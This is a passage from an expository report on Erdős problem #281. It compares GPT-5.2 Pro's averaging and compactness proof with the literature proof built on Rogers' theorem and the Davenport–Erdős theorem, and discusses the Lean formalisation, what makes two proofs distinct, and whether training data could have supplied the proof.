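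With the classes i (mod 4ⁱ) and K = 4, d − c is about 0.0003. For λ = 0.01, the inequality shows that at most about 3.3% of starting points are exceptional. For all the others, the uncovered density is at least 0.65. The starting point 0 is an exception because the later classes eventually remove everything the first four left there.

The same notes prove Birkhoff's theorem from the maximal ergodic theorem. So when Tao replaced Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, he was using a more basic kind of tool. The inequality applies to finite lists of ordinary integers, so a combinatorial proof of #281 can use it without mentioning profinite integers. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this discrete version in 1930. For them it was a preliminary to the more famous continuous version (Casselman 2020, *The Hardy-Littlewood maximal inequality (discrete version)*).

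Okonkwo also reports that Tao called the model's method a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, a standard tool that Hillel Furstenberg introduced to study patterns in sets of integers. The principle usually turns a set of integers of positive upper density into a set of positive measure in a system with a measure-preserving rule, where ergodic theory applies. The proof of #281 goes in the opposite direction, from a set C of positive measure to a set of integers of positive upper density.

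### The Lean formalisation

There is also a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean version was made using Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, and Google's Gemini.

AI helped write the Lean code, but this doesn't weaken the check, because Lean's checker is a conventional program that applies fixed rules of logic, not a language model. It would reject DeepSeek's last step because the density of the final set can't be validly derived from the densities at the finite stages. This makes the check particularly useful for a proof whose main danger is a careless exchange of limits.

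Lean checks that the theorem, as written in Lean, follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that it means the same thing as Erdős and Graham's question. The order of the quantifiers matters most here. If the Lean statement allowed k to depend on the residue choice, it would express only what the averaging argument proves, and the formal proof could stop before Dini's theorem. The definition of density matters too, because the hypothesis has to be about the final uncovered set of ordinary integers. If it were about the limit of the densities at the finite stages, it would assume what the averaging argument is meant to prove. Anyone who relies on the formalisation therefore has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, but doesn't have to check the proof.

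## How does the proof from the older literature work?

The proof from the older literature uses Rogers' theorem, which shows that for any finite list of moduli, choosing residue 0 every time leaves the most integers uncovered. The proof therefore doesn't have to compare infinitely many residue choices, and #281 becomes a question about divisibility. The Davenport–Erdős theorem answers that question. It implies that if the integers divisible by none of the moduli have density 0, then for some k, nearly every integer is already divisible by one of the first k moduli.

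### Rogers' theorem

Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, states the theorem as follows. For any moduli n₁, …, nₖ and any residues a₁, …, aₖ, the classes aᵢ (mod nᵢ) together cover at least as large a density of integers as the classes 0 (mod nᵢ). So Dₖ, the largest density that the first k classes can leave uncovered, is the density of the integers divisible by none of n₁, …, nₖ.

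If the moduli are 4 and 6 and both residues are 0, the classes overlap in the multiples of 12, so they cover 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/3 of the integers and leave 2/3 uncovered. If the classes are instead 0 (mod 4) and 1 (mod 6), they don't overlap, because one contains only even numbers and the other only odd numbers. They then cover 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 of the integers and leave 7/12 uncovered.

The theorem is easy to prove for two moduli. Two residue classes are either disjoint or overlap in a single class modulo the least common multiple of their moduli. Two classes with residue 0 always overlap, since both contain 0, so no other choice of residues gives a larger overlap or covers a smaller share of the integers.

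With three moduli the count is less clear. The covered density is the sum of the three densities, minus the three pairwise overlaps, plus the overlap of all three. Moving the classes apart can remove pairwise overlaps, which increases the coverage, but it can also remove the triple overlap, which reduces it. In other number systems the reduction is sometimes larger than the increase. One example uses the four pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11, added bit by bit without carrying. The sets {00, 01}, {00, 10} and {00, 11} all contain 00 and together cover all four pairs. Shifting the first set by 10 turns it into {10, 11}, and the three sets then cover only 00, 10 and 11. Kucheriaviy gives a family of such examples, and this is the smallest.

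After the shift, any two of the three sets still overlap, but no pair of bits lies in all three. This cannot happen with residue classes of integers, because if every two of three classes share an integer, some integer lies in all three. So if a shift removes the triple overlap, it also removes at least one pairwise overlap, which is at least as large. This proves the case of three moduli, but the general proof does not use the formula because it gets longer with each additional modulus.

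### One prime at a time

Let L be the least common multiple of the moduli, and split it into powers of different primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, an integer modulo L amounts to a list of remainders, one for each prime power. For L = 12, the list has one remainder modulo 4 and one modulo 3.

A class a (mod n) puts a separate condition on each entry of the list. The entry for a prime p must agree with a modulo the highest power of p that divides n. The remainders that satisfy this condition form a *p-adic ball* with centre a. Two balls for the same prime are either disjoint or nested (one contains the other), because agreement modulo a higher power of p implies agreement modulo every lower power. If both balls have centre 0, they are nested.

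We now pick one prime p and hold all the other entries of the list fixed. Those entries rule out some of the classes, and each remaining class covers a ball of values for the p-entry. Together, these balls cover at least as many values as the largest one. If we move all the balls to centre 0, they become nested, so together they cover exactly as many values as the largest one. The move therefore cannot increase the number of covered values.

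This holds whatever the other entries are, so summing over all their possible values shows that the number of covered remainders modulo L has not increased. The move doesn't change the conditions at the other primes, so we can repeat it for each of them in turn. After the last prime, every class is 0 (mod nᵢ) and the coverage has never increased, which proves the theorem.

For the moduli 4 and 6, the proof uses two moves, starting from the classes 0 (mod 4) and 1 (mod 6). For each remainder modulo 3, the table shows which remainders modulo 4 the classes cover.

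| Remainder modulo 3 | 0 (mod 4) and 1 (mod 6) | After the move for 2: 0 (mod 4) and 4 (mod 6) | After the move for 3: 0 (mod 4) and 0 (mod 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total covered, out of 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In the second class, the remainder modulo 4 must be odd. The move for the prime 2 changes "odd" to "even", so the second class's ball {1, 3} becomes {0, 2}, which overlaps the first class's ball {0}. The move for the prime 3 only shifts the overlap to another row.

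Tao's blog post states the theorem for finite cyclic groups, which are equivalent to the integers modulo L, and his proof prompted Kucheriaviy's paper. Kucheriaviy uses the same argument, one factor at a time, and determines which finite commutative rings the theorem extends to. In these rings, ideals take the place of the multiples of n, and the analogue of Rogers' theorem holds for all ideals exactly when the ring splits into factors within which the ideals are nested. For the integers modulo L, these factors correspond to the prime powers, so the nesting of balls is the only special fact about the integers that the proof uses. Tao also mentioned that the theorem follows from the method of compressions, a technique from combinatorics.

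### Why the all-zero choice still needs a theorem

When every residue is 0, the classes cover the *set of multiples*, which is the set of integers divisible by at least one modulus. Let Mₖ be the set of multiples of the first k moduli, δₖ its density, and M the set of multiples of the whole infinite list. As k grows, δₖ increases to a limit δ. By Rogers' theorem, Dₖ = 1 − δₖ, so the question in #281 is whether δ = 1.

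The hypothesis implies that M has density 1, but it gives no direct information about the sets Mₖ. The proof still has to show that the density of M is δ. This is easy when the sum of the reciprocals 1/nᵢ is finite, because the moduli after the k-th then add at most the rest of that sum to the density, and the rest shrinks to 0 as k grows. But the hypothesis of #281 forces the sum to be infinite, so this argument does not apply.

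When the sum is infinite, M may have no density. Besicovitch's 1934 examples of this come from a fact Erdős recorded in *Note on sequences of integers* (1935). Given any positive bound, there are arbitrarily large numbers a for which the integers with a divisor between a and 2a have density below that bound. The first block of moduli consists of all the integers from a + 1 to 2a, where a is chosen to make this density less than 1/8. The second block is built in the same way from a much larger a, with a density below 1/16, and later blocks use 1/32, 1/64 and so on. The multiples of the moduli in any finite number of blocks have density less than 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4, so δ is at most 1/4.

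But every modulus is a multiple of itself. At the end of each block, when N = 2a, M contains all the integers from a + 1 to 2a, which is half of the integers up to N. If each block starts far enough after the previous one, the share of multiples keeps falling back to about 1/4 or less before the next block begins and rising to at least 1/2 by that block's end.

Longer blocks make the swing more extreme. Filaseta and colleagues cite an early result of Erdős implying that the integers with a divisor between N and a slightly higher power of N, such as N^1.001, can have small density if the exponent is close enough to 1. At the end of such a block, almost every integer up to that point is in M. Blocks of this kind can repeatedly bring the share of multiples arbitrarily close to 1, although the finite stages never cover more than a quarter of the integers. For the all-zero choice, the proof therefore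 has to use the fact that the uncovered share stays near 0, not just that it keeps returning there.

### The Davenport–Erdős theorem

Davenport and Erdős proved in *On sequences of positive integers* (1936) that δ is the lower density of M. The share of multiples can rise far above δ infinitely often, as in Besicovitch's examples, but it always comes back down to δ or close to it. They also proved that M always has a *logarithmic density*, equal to δ. The logarithmic density of a set is the limit, as x grows, of the sum of 1/n over its members n up to x, divided by log x. This weighting often smooths out swings that prevent an ordinary density. For example, the share of integers whose first digit is 1 swings between 1/9 and 5/9, but their logarithmic density is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301.

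The proof uses a random positive integer that equals n with probability n⁻ˢ/ζ(s), where s > 1 so that the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … is finite. We write Pₛ(S) for the probability that this integer lies in a set S. The multiples of a have probability a⁻ˢ, because am is a⁻ˢ times as likely as m for every m. As s falls to 1, this probability rises to 1/a, the density of the multiples of a.

The same is true of finitely many moduli. For example, the multiples of 4 or 6 have probability 4⁻ˢ + 6⁻ˢ − 12⁻ˢ. This is 1/12 when s = 2 and about 0.29 when s = 1.1, and it rises to 1/3 as s falls to 1.

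For a set of multiples, the probability always rises as s falls. We can see this by building the random integer from its prime factors. The integer is divisible by pʲ with probability p⁻ʲˢ, independently for different primes p. So we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each prime, and let the exponent of p be the largest j for which that number is at most p⁻ʲˢ. If we keep the same draws and lower s, the thresholds p⁻ʲˢ rise, so every exponent stays the same or goes up, and the new integer is a multiple of the old one. If the old integer was divisible by one of the moduli, the new one is too. Davenport and Erdős worked with infinite series instead of random integers, but their proof of this step uses the equivalent fact that if n is not in a set of multiples, none of its divisors is.

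So Pₛ(Mₖ) increases when k grows, and it also increases when s falls. Its limit in either direction is therefore a supremum, the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. Suprema can be taken in either order, so

lim Pₛ(M) = supₛ supₖ Pₛ(Mₖ) = supₖ supₛ Pₛ(Mₖ) = supₖ δₖ = δ,

where the limit is for s falling to 1. In particular, Pₛ(M) is never more than δ.

To get from these probabilities back to density, note that Pₛ(M) is a weighted average of the shares of M among the integers from 1 to N, taken over all N. The weight of the share up to N is

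N · (N⁻ˢ − (N + 1)⁻ˢ) / ζ(s).

These weights add up to 1, and each tends to 0 as s falls to 1, because ζ(s) grows without limit. The contribution of any fixed number of early shares therefore also tends to 0. If the share of M were above δ + 0.01 for every N from some point on, then Pₛ(M) would eventually be at least about δ + 0.01, which is impossible. So the lower density of M is at most δ. It is also at least δ, because M contains every Mₖ and so has lower density at least δₖ. This proves the part of the theorem needed for #281. For the logarithmic density, Davenport and Erdős also used a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood that turns facts about such weighted sums into facts about the sums up to x.

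### Where zero residues are essential

The classes i (mod 4ⁱ) show what goes wrong with other residues. Together they cover every positive integer, but any finite number of them cover less than a third of the integers. The class 1 (mod 4) contains 1, and when s is large nearly all the probability is on the integer 1. So the probability of this class is close to 1 for large s, about 0.65 when s = 2, and approaches 1/4 as s falls to 1. The probability of a set of multiples rises as s falls. The argument with the random draws doesn't apply here because a number in 1 (mod 4) can have multiples outside the class.

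Without that monotonicity, the order of the limits matters. The union of all the classes i (mod 4ⁱ) has probability 1 for every s > 1. But if we keep only the first k classes and let s fall to 1, the probability tends to a limit below 1/3 for every k. The Davenport–Erdős theorem therefore can't be applied directly to an arbitrary choice of residues. Problem #486 on Erdős Problems is whether the uncovered set still has a logarithmic density when any set of residues may be removed for each modulus. Only the case in which the residue is always 0 is credited to Davenport and Erdős on the site. Even if the answer is yes in general, it wouldn't replace Rogers' theorem in the proof of #281, because the logarithmic density need not equal the limit of the densities left uncovered by the first k classes. For i (mod 4ⁱ), the logarithmic density of the uncovered positive integers is 0, while that limit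 is about 0.668.

### The elementary proof of 1951

In a second paper also titled *On sequences of positive integers* (1951), Davenport and Erdős called their first proof "somewhat indirect" and gave an elementary one, which replaces the parameter s with a growing list of primes.

The proof uses the integers whose prime factors are all among the first k primes. The sum of their reciprocals is finite because it equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/p) over those primes. Let Bₖ be the fraction of this sum that comes from members of M. Bₖ is also the ordinary density of the multiples of the moduli whose prime factors are all among the first k primes. The simple case applies here because the reciprocals of these moduli have a finite sum. As k grows, every modulus is eventually included, and Bₖ rises to δ.

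The next step is to sum the reciprocals of the members of M up to x. The members that are multiples of one of the included moduli contribute about Bₖ log x. The others contribute at most C(δ − Bₖ) log x for some constant C, by a standard estimate for the product over primes. Dividing by log x and then letting k grow shows that the logarithmic density of M is at most δ. It is also at least δ, because it is never below the lower density, which is at least δ.

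Huck's *On the logarithmic probability that a random integral ideal is A-free* (2017) extended the theorem to other number systems with small changes to this argument. Tenenbaum's *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later* (2019) describes the theorem as "general and deep". Tenenbaum had long expected one of its consequences to have a simple direct proof, but every proof he found was essentially equivalent to the theorem.

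### The lines that settle #281

Suppose that every residue choice leaves a set of density 0 uncovered, and let ε > 0.

1. The all-zero choice leaves density 0, so the set of multiples M has density 1, and its lower density is also 1.
2. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, δₖ tends to 1, so there is a k with 1 − δₖ < ε.
3. By Rogers' theorem, any choice of the first k classes leaves a density of at most 1 − δₖ uncovered, which is less than ε.

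The number k depends only on the moduli and ε, as the problem requires. The proof applies the hypothesis only to the all-zero choice of residues, no matter which choice we want to bound.

It is therefore enough to check the hypothesis for the all-zero choice. Number theorists call a list of moduli a *Behrend sequence* if its set of multiples has density 1. For such a list, steps 2 and 3 show that every other residue choice also leaves density 0, so the sequences that satisfy the hypothesis of #281 are exactly the Behrend sequences. For example, the primes form a Behrend sequence, but the even numbers do not. According to *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later*, the structure of Behrend sequences "long intrigued Erdős", which makes it more surprising that he asked #281 without mentioning the connection.

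### The history of Rogers' theorem

C. A. Rogers never published the theorem himself. It appears on pages 242 to 244 of Halberstam and Roth's 1966 book *Sequences*, where its main use, as Tao noted, is to simplify the proof of another theorem of Erdős.

In January 2026 Tao found only three citations of the theorem: a 1996 paper by Lewis, the 2007 paper by Filaseta and his colleagues, and a brief mention in a 2008 paper by Ford, one of those colleagues. The 2007 paper was mainly about residues that cover as much as possible, so a theorem about residues that cover as little as possible was of little use there.

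Tao's list was incomplete. *Covering systems with the sum of the reciprocals of the moduli* (2024) uses the theorem to show that one group of classes in a covering system must cover at least as much as it would with zero residues, and cites page 242 of the book. Kucheriaviy also found that R. J. Simpson had independently proved an equivalent result, as a lemma in a 1986 paper on exact coverings of the integers. The missing half of the argument had therefore been in print in two places since 1986, although neither was easy to find.

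Hesseling and Ramírez (2026) later used Rogers' theorem to prove a version for real numbers, in *Duffin-Schaeffer Examples, Real Residue Systems, and Bohr-Set Primes*. They replaced the integers in each class with short intervals centred on real numbers spaced nᵢ apart. They proved that the intervals cover the least length when all the centres are shifted to multiples of nᵢ, provided the half-width of the intervals is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or a higher power of 1/2. Their proof extends Rogers' theorem to centres at halves, quarters, eighths and so on. They needed the result for a problem about approximating real numbers by fractions.

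The 1936 theorem was never obscure in the same way. Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös* includes a review that states it in a few lines, and Erdős still described it in an article on his favourite problems more than sixty years after Besicovitch's discovery. This fits Tao's explanation, in his exchange with Tenenbaum, that Erdős had missed or forgotten Rogers' theorem when he and Graham posed #281. Erdős might well have seen Rogers' theorem in a book that used it to shorten one of his own proofs. But because the book used it for another purpose, he could easily have forgotten it fourteen years later.

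### Did an earlier solution exist?

All the parts of the three-step argument were in print by 1966, fourteen years before Erdős and Graham asked the question. But no one is known to have put them together before KoishiChan's comment in January 2026.

Someone may have noticed the connection privately. Tenenbaum is the most likely person, since he had studied sets of multiples for decades and had pointed out Rogers' theorem to five experts before their 2007 paper appeared. But as far as Tao reported, Tenenbaum did not claim in his reply to have solved the problem before. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof is therefore the earliest known complete proof of #281.

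## In what respects do the two proofs differ?

Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different" from the literature proof without saying how. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as a different proof, and mathematicians have no agreed definition.

### When are two proofs the same?

Mathematicians often re-prove theorems long known to be true. New proofs that there are infinitely many primes, for example, have shown more about how theorems depend on one another (Quanta Magazine, *Why Mathematicians Re-Prove What They Already Know*, 2023). *Why Do We Re-Prove Theorems?* (Dawson, 2000) suggests that this practice supports the philosopher Yehuda Rav's view that mathematical knowledge lies in proofs rather than theorems, and asks how mathematicians judge whether a proof is "conceptually distinct from its predecessors".

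Timothy Gowers raised the same question in a 2007 blog post, *When are two proofs essentially the same?*, and wondered whether anyone can ever give a completely compelling argument that two proofs are genuinely different. In a reply, Tao suggested, among other things, comparing proofs conceptually, by their heuristics and outlines. In a forum discussion started by Roberts (2011), the philosopher David Corfield preferred this approach, but a participant called zskoda objected that the hardest part of a finished proof is often in its details. For example, Vladimir Voevodsky succeeded with an outline that others had already tried in algebraic geometry and failed to carry out. For zskoda, two proofs are similar only if the hard facts in them are parallel.

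Logicians have looked for a more exact way to compare proofs. David Hilbert considered adding a 24th problem to his 1900 list, and wrote that anyone with two proofs of a theorem should either reduce one to the other or find out which different premises and "auxiliary means" they use. His notes for the problem appear in Straßburger's *The Problem of Proof Identity*.

The standard way to attempt such a reduction is to rewrite both proofs without lemmas or detours and see whether the results, called normal forms, are the same. This can show that a proof in new vocabulary uses an old argument. In 1955 Furstenberg used topology to prove that there are infinitely many primes, but Straßburger points out that eliminating the lemmas from Furstenberg's proof leaves Euclid's proof.

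The method is rarely practical, though, since eliminating the lemmas can make a one-page proof larger than the universe. Došen developed the theory in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, but conceded that applying it to two actual proofs of, say, Pythagoras' theorem might seem hopeless. Alama's *Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014) quotes this concession and takes a more modest approach. It uses a theorem-proving program to search for every proof the program can find, then compares the proofs line by line. For a version of the Chinese remainder theorem, the program found two proofs, of 38 and 51 lines, with 37 lines in common.

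*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two proofs are the same with 19 measures of the distance between them. In tests on three theorems in Lean, the measures that best matched mathematicians' intuition compare everything a proof depends on, including what its lemmas depend on. Another measure compares the hypotheses each proof uses, because a proof that doesn't use one of them proves a stronger theorem.

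This work suggests comparing the two proofs of #281 by their key ideas, their ingredients, how much of the hypothesis they use, what else they yield, and how easily one converts into the other. This report derives the entries in the table from the steps of each proof.

| | GPT-5.2 Pro proof | Literature proof |
|---|---|---|
| Key idea | Average over shifts of the classes | Compare every residue choice with the all-zero choice |
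| Main ingredients | Haar measure, Fatou's lemma or Birkhoff's theorem, compactness | Prime factorisation, Rogers' theorem, the Davenport–Erdős theorem |
| Where it uses the hypothesis | Shifts of every residue choice | The all-zero choice only |
| What it shows about k | That a suitable k exists | Which k is the smallest that works |
| Several classes removed per modulus | Still works, if the hypothesis covers all shifts | Does not carry over |
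| Sublattices of a two-dimensional grid | Still works | Fails, because Rogers' theorem is false there |

### Ideas and ingredients

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof finds a shift of the congruence classes that leaves many integers uncovered. The literature proof shows that choosing 0 for every class leaves the most integers uncovered, so it only has to deal with that choice.

Prime numbers play no part in the GPT-5.2 Pro proof, which never factorises a modulus. The literature proof relies on factorisation in both halves.

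The two proofs differ even when the theorems they cite are written out in full. Comparing only the visible lines would be misleading, because the literature proof takes three lines by citing two theorems, and Nikolaou found that proofs by citation look unlike the arguments they cite. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses Birkhoff's theorem, which rests on a maximal inequality. The literature proof uses Rogers' theorem, which rests on nested p-adic balls, and the Davenport–Erdős theorem, which rests on a random integer built from its prime factors. The full arguments share little apart from elementary facts, such as that finitely many congruence classes form a repeating pattern.

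Versions of the same proof differ much less than the two proofs do. Tao's version of the GPT-5.2 Pro argument replaces Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, but it still finds a good shift and needs the hypothesis for shifted choices. In the literature proof, Davenport and Erdős's elementary 1951 proof of their theorem can replace their 1936 proof without changing the rest of the argument.

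### A stronger theorem

Because the literature proof uses the hypothesis for only one residue choice, it proves more than Erdős and Graham asked:

*If the integers divisible by none of the moduli have density 0, then for every ε > 0 there is a k such that any choice of the first k classes leaves a density of less than ε uncovered.*

This is much easier to apply. For example, if the moduli are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, the only positive integer divisible by none of them is 1, so the condition holds and the conclusion follows for every choice of residues.

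GPT-5.2 Pro's proof doesn't give this theorem. To show that the all-zero choice leaves little uncovered after finitely many congruences, it requires that, for almost every x, the shifted choices −xᵢ (mod nᵢ) leave density 0 uncovered once all the congruences are used. The shift that leaves all the residues at 0 has probability 0, so a result about that shift alone doesn't help an argument based on averages.

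In the end the two theorems apply to the same lists of moduli, the Behrend sequences, but the GPT-5.2 Pro proof doesn't show this.

### The best k

The literature proof also identifies the smallest k that works for a given ε. It is the first k for which the integers divisible by none of n₁, …, nₖ have density less than ε. By Rogers' theorem, this k works for every choice of congruence classes, and any smaller k fails when every class is 0 mod nᵢ.

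Take the moduli 2, 3, 4, 5, … again, with ε = 1/4. The moduli 4 and 6 add no new multiples, so the densities are the same as for the primes alone: 4/15 after the modulus 6 and 8/35 after the modulus 7. So k = 6 is the smallest that works, and two short calculations are enough to show it. With only the GPT-5.2 Pro proof, we would have to search for k, which for k = 1 to 6 means checking

2 + 6 + 24 + 120 + 720 + 5,040 = 5,912 choices.

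Neither proof gives a k that depends on ε alone, because no such k exists. If every modulus is above 1,000, then k classes cover less than k/1,000 of the integers, so leaving less than half uncovered requires more than 500 classes.

Both proofs also give information about lists that don't satisfy the hypothesis. For any list of moduli, the averaging and compactness arguments show that Dₖ, the largest density that the first k classes can leave uncovered, tends to the largest upper density that the whole list can leave uncovered under any choice of residues. The literature proof shows that this limit is the upper density left uncovered when all residues are zero. For the even moduli 2, 4, 6, …, the limit is 1/2.

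### Removing several classes for each modulus

GPT-5.2 Pro's argument is more general in one direction, because it also applies when we remove rᵢ different classes for each modulus nᵢ instead of one. If every selection of classes leaves density 0 in the end, then a single k again works for every selection.

The proof hardly changes when rᵢ different classes are removed for each modulus nᵢ. For a fixed selection, C is now the set of profinite integers that avoid all the removed classes. A shift keeps the rᵢ classes modulo nᵢ different, so it produces another selection of the same kind, and the hypothesis applies to that one too. The compactness argument requires only finitely many options for each modulus, and this is still the case.

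The hypothesis has to cover all shifts of the selection, because density 0 for a single selection doesn't imply that the finite stages leave a set of small density. The Hacker News reader's example, which uses the remainders below 2ⁿ modulo 6ⁿ, removes every positive integer in the end but less than half of them at any finite stage. By the averaging argument, some shift of this selection leaves an upper density of more than 1/2, so a hypothesis that covers all shifts excludes the example.

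The literature proof does not obviously extend to this setting, because it sets every residue to 0, which is impossible when the classes for a modulus must be different. Taking the smallest remainders instead does not work either. If we remove two classes modulo 4 and two modulo 6, choosing remainders 0 and 1 for both moduli leaves 1/3 of the integers, but choosing 0 and 2 for both removes only even numbers and leaves 1/2.

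We could still apply Rogers' theorem to one class per modulus and ignore the rest, but the resulting bound can be far too weak. Suppose the moduli are the squares of the primes (4, 9, 25, …), and we remove p classes for each p². These moduli are pairwise coprime, so whichever classes we remove, the density left is the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes used, which tends to 0 as we include more primes. The bound from Rogers' theorem only falls to about 0.61.

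### From the number line to a grid

The difference between the proofs is clearer in a two-dimensional version of #281. This version replaces the integers with the grid of points (x, y), where x and y are integers. It replaces the multiples of a modulus with a sublattice, such as the points where x is even or the points where x + y is even. The sublattice must contain (0, 0), be closed under addition and subtraction, and have only finitely many different shifted copies. These copies replace the residue classes, and we measure density in larger and larger squares.

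GPT-5.2 Pro's proof still works in two dimensions. The profinite integers have a two-dimensional counterpart with its own Haar measure. We average over the points of an N × N square instead of N consecutive integers, and again some shift leaves at least the average share uncovered. Compactness then gives a single k that works for all choices, as before.

Rogers' theorem, however, is false on the grid. Every point has x even, y even or x + y even, so with no shifts these three sublattices cover everything. But if we replace "x even" with "x odd", the three classes miss every point with x even and y odd, which is a quarter of the grid. (This is Kucheriaviy's example with pairs of bits, repeated across the plane.)

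The stronger theorem is also false there. If the list continues with the points whose coordinates are both divisible by 4, then by 8, by 16 and so on, the unshifted sublattices cover the whole grid. But if "x odd" replaces "x even" and nothing else is shifted, a quarter of the grid is never covered, because the later sublattices contain only points with y even.

Neither proof is just the other in different notation, and the grid gives something close to the compelling argument that Gowers asked about. The GPT-5.2 Pro proof uses only shifts, averages and compactness, which are all available on the grid. These tools alone can't show that the all-zero choice is enough, because they would then show it on the grid too, where it is false. The literature proof depends on Rogers' theorem, so it can't establish the grid version of #281, which is true.

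### Where the proofs meet

An important step in both proofs is to justify exchanging the limits in N and k. The literature proof does this using monotonicity under divisibility, while GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses compactness and the fact that shifts preserve Haar measure.

Both proofs also replace density with a probability measure. Davenport and Erdős give each positive integer n a probability proportional to n⁻ˢ, while GPT-5.2 Pro uses Haar measure. As s falls to 1, the probability of any residue class under the first measure tends to its Haar measure.

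The Davenport–Erdős theorem translates naturally into the language of the other proof. Let C again be the set of profinite integers that no class covers, with every residue chosen to be 0. The theorem implies that the walk 1, 2, 3, … meets C with upper density exactly μ(C). The averaging argument shows that for any choice of residues, a walk from *some* starting point does this. So Davenport and Erdős proved a more precise result about a special case, which averaging can't recover because it guarantees nothing about a particular starting point.

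Parts of the two proofs can also be combined into a third, which needs neither the Davenport–Erdős theorem nor Dini's theorem and still finds the best k. GPT-5.2 Pro's averaging argument is used only for the all-zero choice, whose shifts all leave density 0 by the hypothesis of #281. It shows that the density left by the first k classes with residue 0 tends to 0, and Rogers' theorem extends this to every other choice with the same k. The Davenport–Erdős theorem can't be combined with the compactness argument, because the theorem deals with one residue choice and the compactness argument requires the uncovered density to tend to 0 for every choice.

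Both proofs have one part that controls the limit and another that makes k uniform. But to turn one proof into the other, we would have to replace both parts.

The two proofs of #281 differ much more than Furstenberg's and Euclid's proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Nikolaou ran formal versions of those two proofs on finite lists that supposedly contained every prime, and both returned the same missing prime, the smallest prime factor of the product of the list plus 1. A similar comparison for #281 starts with a list of moduli for which the conclusion fails and looks at which residue choice each proof gives as a violation of the hypothesis. The literature proof always gives the all-zero choice, while GPT-5.2 Pro's proof gives an unspecified shift of a choice that is bad at every stage. These choices may agree, but the proofs don't guarantee that they do.

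### How much weight can "rather different" bear?

Mathematicians disagree about how much two proofs differ, even when careers depend on the answer. Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, describes a dispute over the Arnold conjecture in geometry, which Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono proved in 1996. After a long online discussion in 2012 about whether that proof was complete, Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim published a revised one. Fukaya thought the revision added only minor technicalities, while others considered its clarifications too substantial to dismiss. Wagner doubts that any general criterion could settle such cases.

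Sangwin and Tanswell, in *Developing new picture proofs* (2023), are more hopeful. They explore the conjecture that one can identify the main ideas of a proof, and that proofs in very different styles can share them. Their example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n², which has many short proofs. Wagner uses the same theorem to argue the opposite. A proof that counts pairs of coordinates looks distinct from an induction proof, but it relies on background facts that themselves need induction, so whether the two are different depends on how much of the background one includes.

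AI systems have made the question more common, because they can produce many proofs of the same result. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, 68 conjectures from Bloom's list to prove or disprove in Lean. Over repeated attempts it settled three of them more than once, and they sorted the results by argument:

| Problem | Formal solutions | Distinct arguments |
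|---|---|---|
| #1, on sets of integers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 disproofs | 1 |
| #74, on colouring graphs that are nearly bipartite | 6 disproofs | 3 |
| #126, on the prime factors of sums of pairs | 4 proofs | 3 |

Lean had verified all twelve solutions, but it treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical, so Adamczewski and Bloom had to judge for themselves which proofs were distinct. They described their counts as the result of a first, superficial look, and called the distinctness of proofs "a subtle and subjective matter". Another reader might merge two of the three arguments for #74, or split one.

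Their counts also make the difference Tao remarked on less surprising. If one model can find three distinct arguments for the same problem, two proofs of #281 with separate histories may well differ.

The proofs of #281 are easier to compare than most, because they differ in what they establish as well as in style. One gives the best k and needs the hypothesis for a single residue choice, while the other extends to several classes per modulus and to the grid. Someone comparing only the outlines could still call them related, since both exchange two limits and then make k uniform. But they are far apart by zskoda's standard, which looks at the hard facts inside each proof, so "rather different" is a fair and, if anything, cautious description.

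## Could the training data have supplied the proof?

Two proofs can differ without either being original. GPT-5.2 Pro learned from an enormous collection of texts that OpenAI has not published, and the proof could have come out of that training in at least four ways:

1. The model reproduced the literature proof.
2. It reproduced a text unknown to Tao and KoishiChan that already answered the question by averaging over shifts.
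3. It adapted an averaging argument that someone had written for a different problem.
4. It assembled the proof itself from textbook techniques.

The difference between the proofs is strong evidence that the model did not copy the literature proof. The difference gives no reason to prefer any of the other three cases, because we would expect it in all of them.

Another, simpler reason to doubt copying is that no one is known to have combined the two older theorems before the model replied, so the training data probably contained them only separately, if at all. The Davenport–Erdős theorem is well known and was almost certainly in that data. It may even have made the model more inclined to answer "yes", but the proof would not show this influence.

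### The facts of the run

Somani sent only one prompt, so he did not use follow-up questions to steer the model towards ergodic theory. The conversation he shared is less informative about the model's sources.

The reported 41 minutes are hard to interpret. Reproducing a memorised proof should take less time, but the model may have spent much of that time checking it. Long waits are also normal for the Pro models. One user reported waiting about 30 minutes for them to transcribe one page of a poor scan.

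Nobody appears to have reported whether the model could search the web while working on #281. By contrast, for problem #1196, discussed online in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, the user told the model in the prompt not to search. Even with search, the model could not have found KoishiChan's comment on #281, which did not exist yet, and Bloom's page contained only easy observations. It could still have found lecture notes on ergodic theory or a paper with a similar argument.

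The visible reasoning also doesn't establish whether the training data supplied the proof, because ChatGPT shows users only summaries of a model's reasoning. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the text of his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, describes current AI tools as "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process" and says this is particularly true of proprietary models. A human author can describe the false starts and say which paper suggested the idea, but there is no comparable account for GPT-5.2 Pro's proof.

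### Was Rogers' theorem out of reach?

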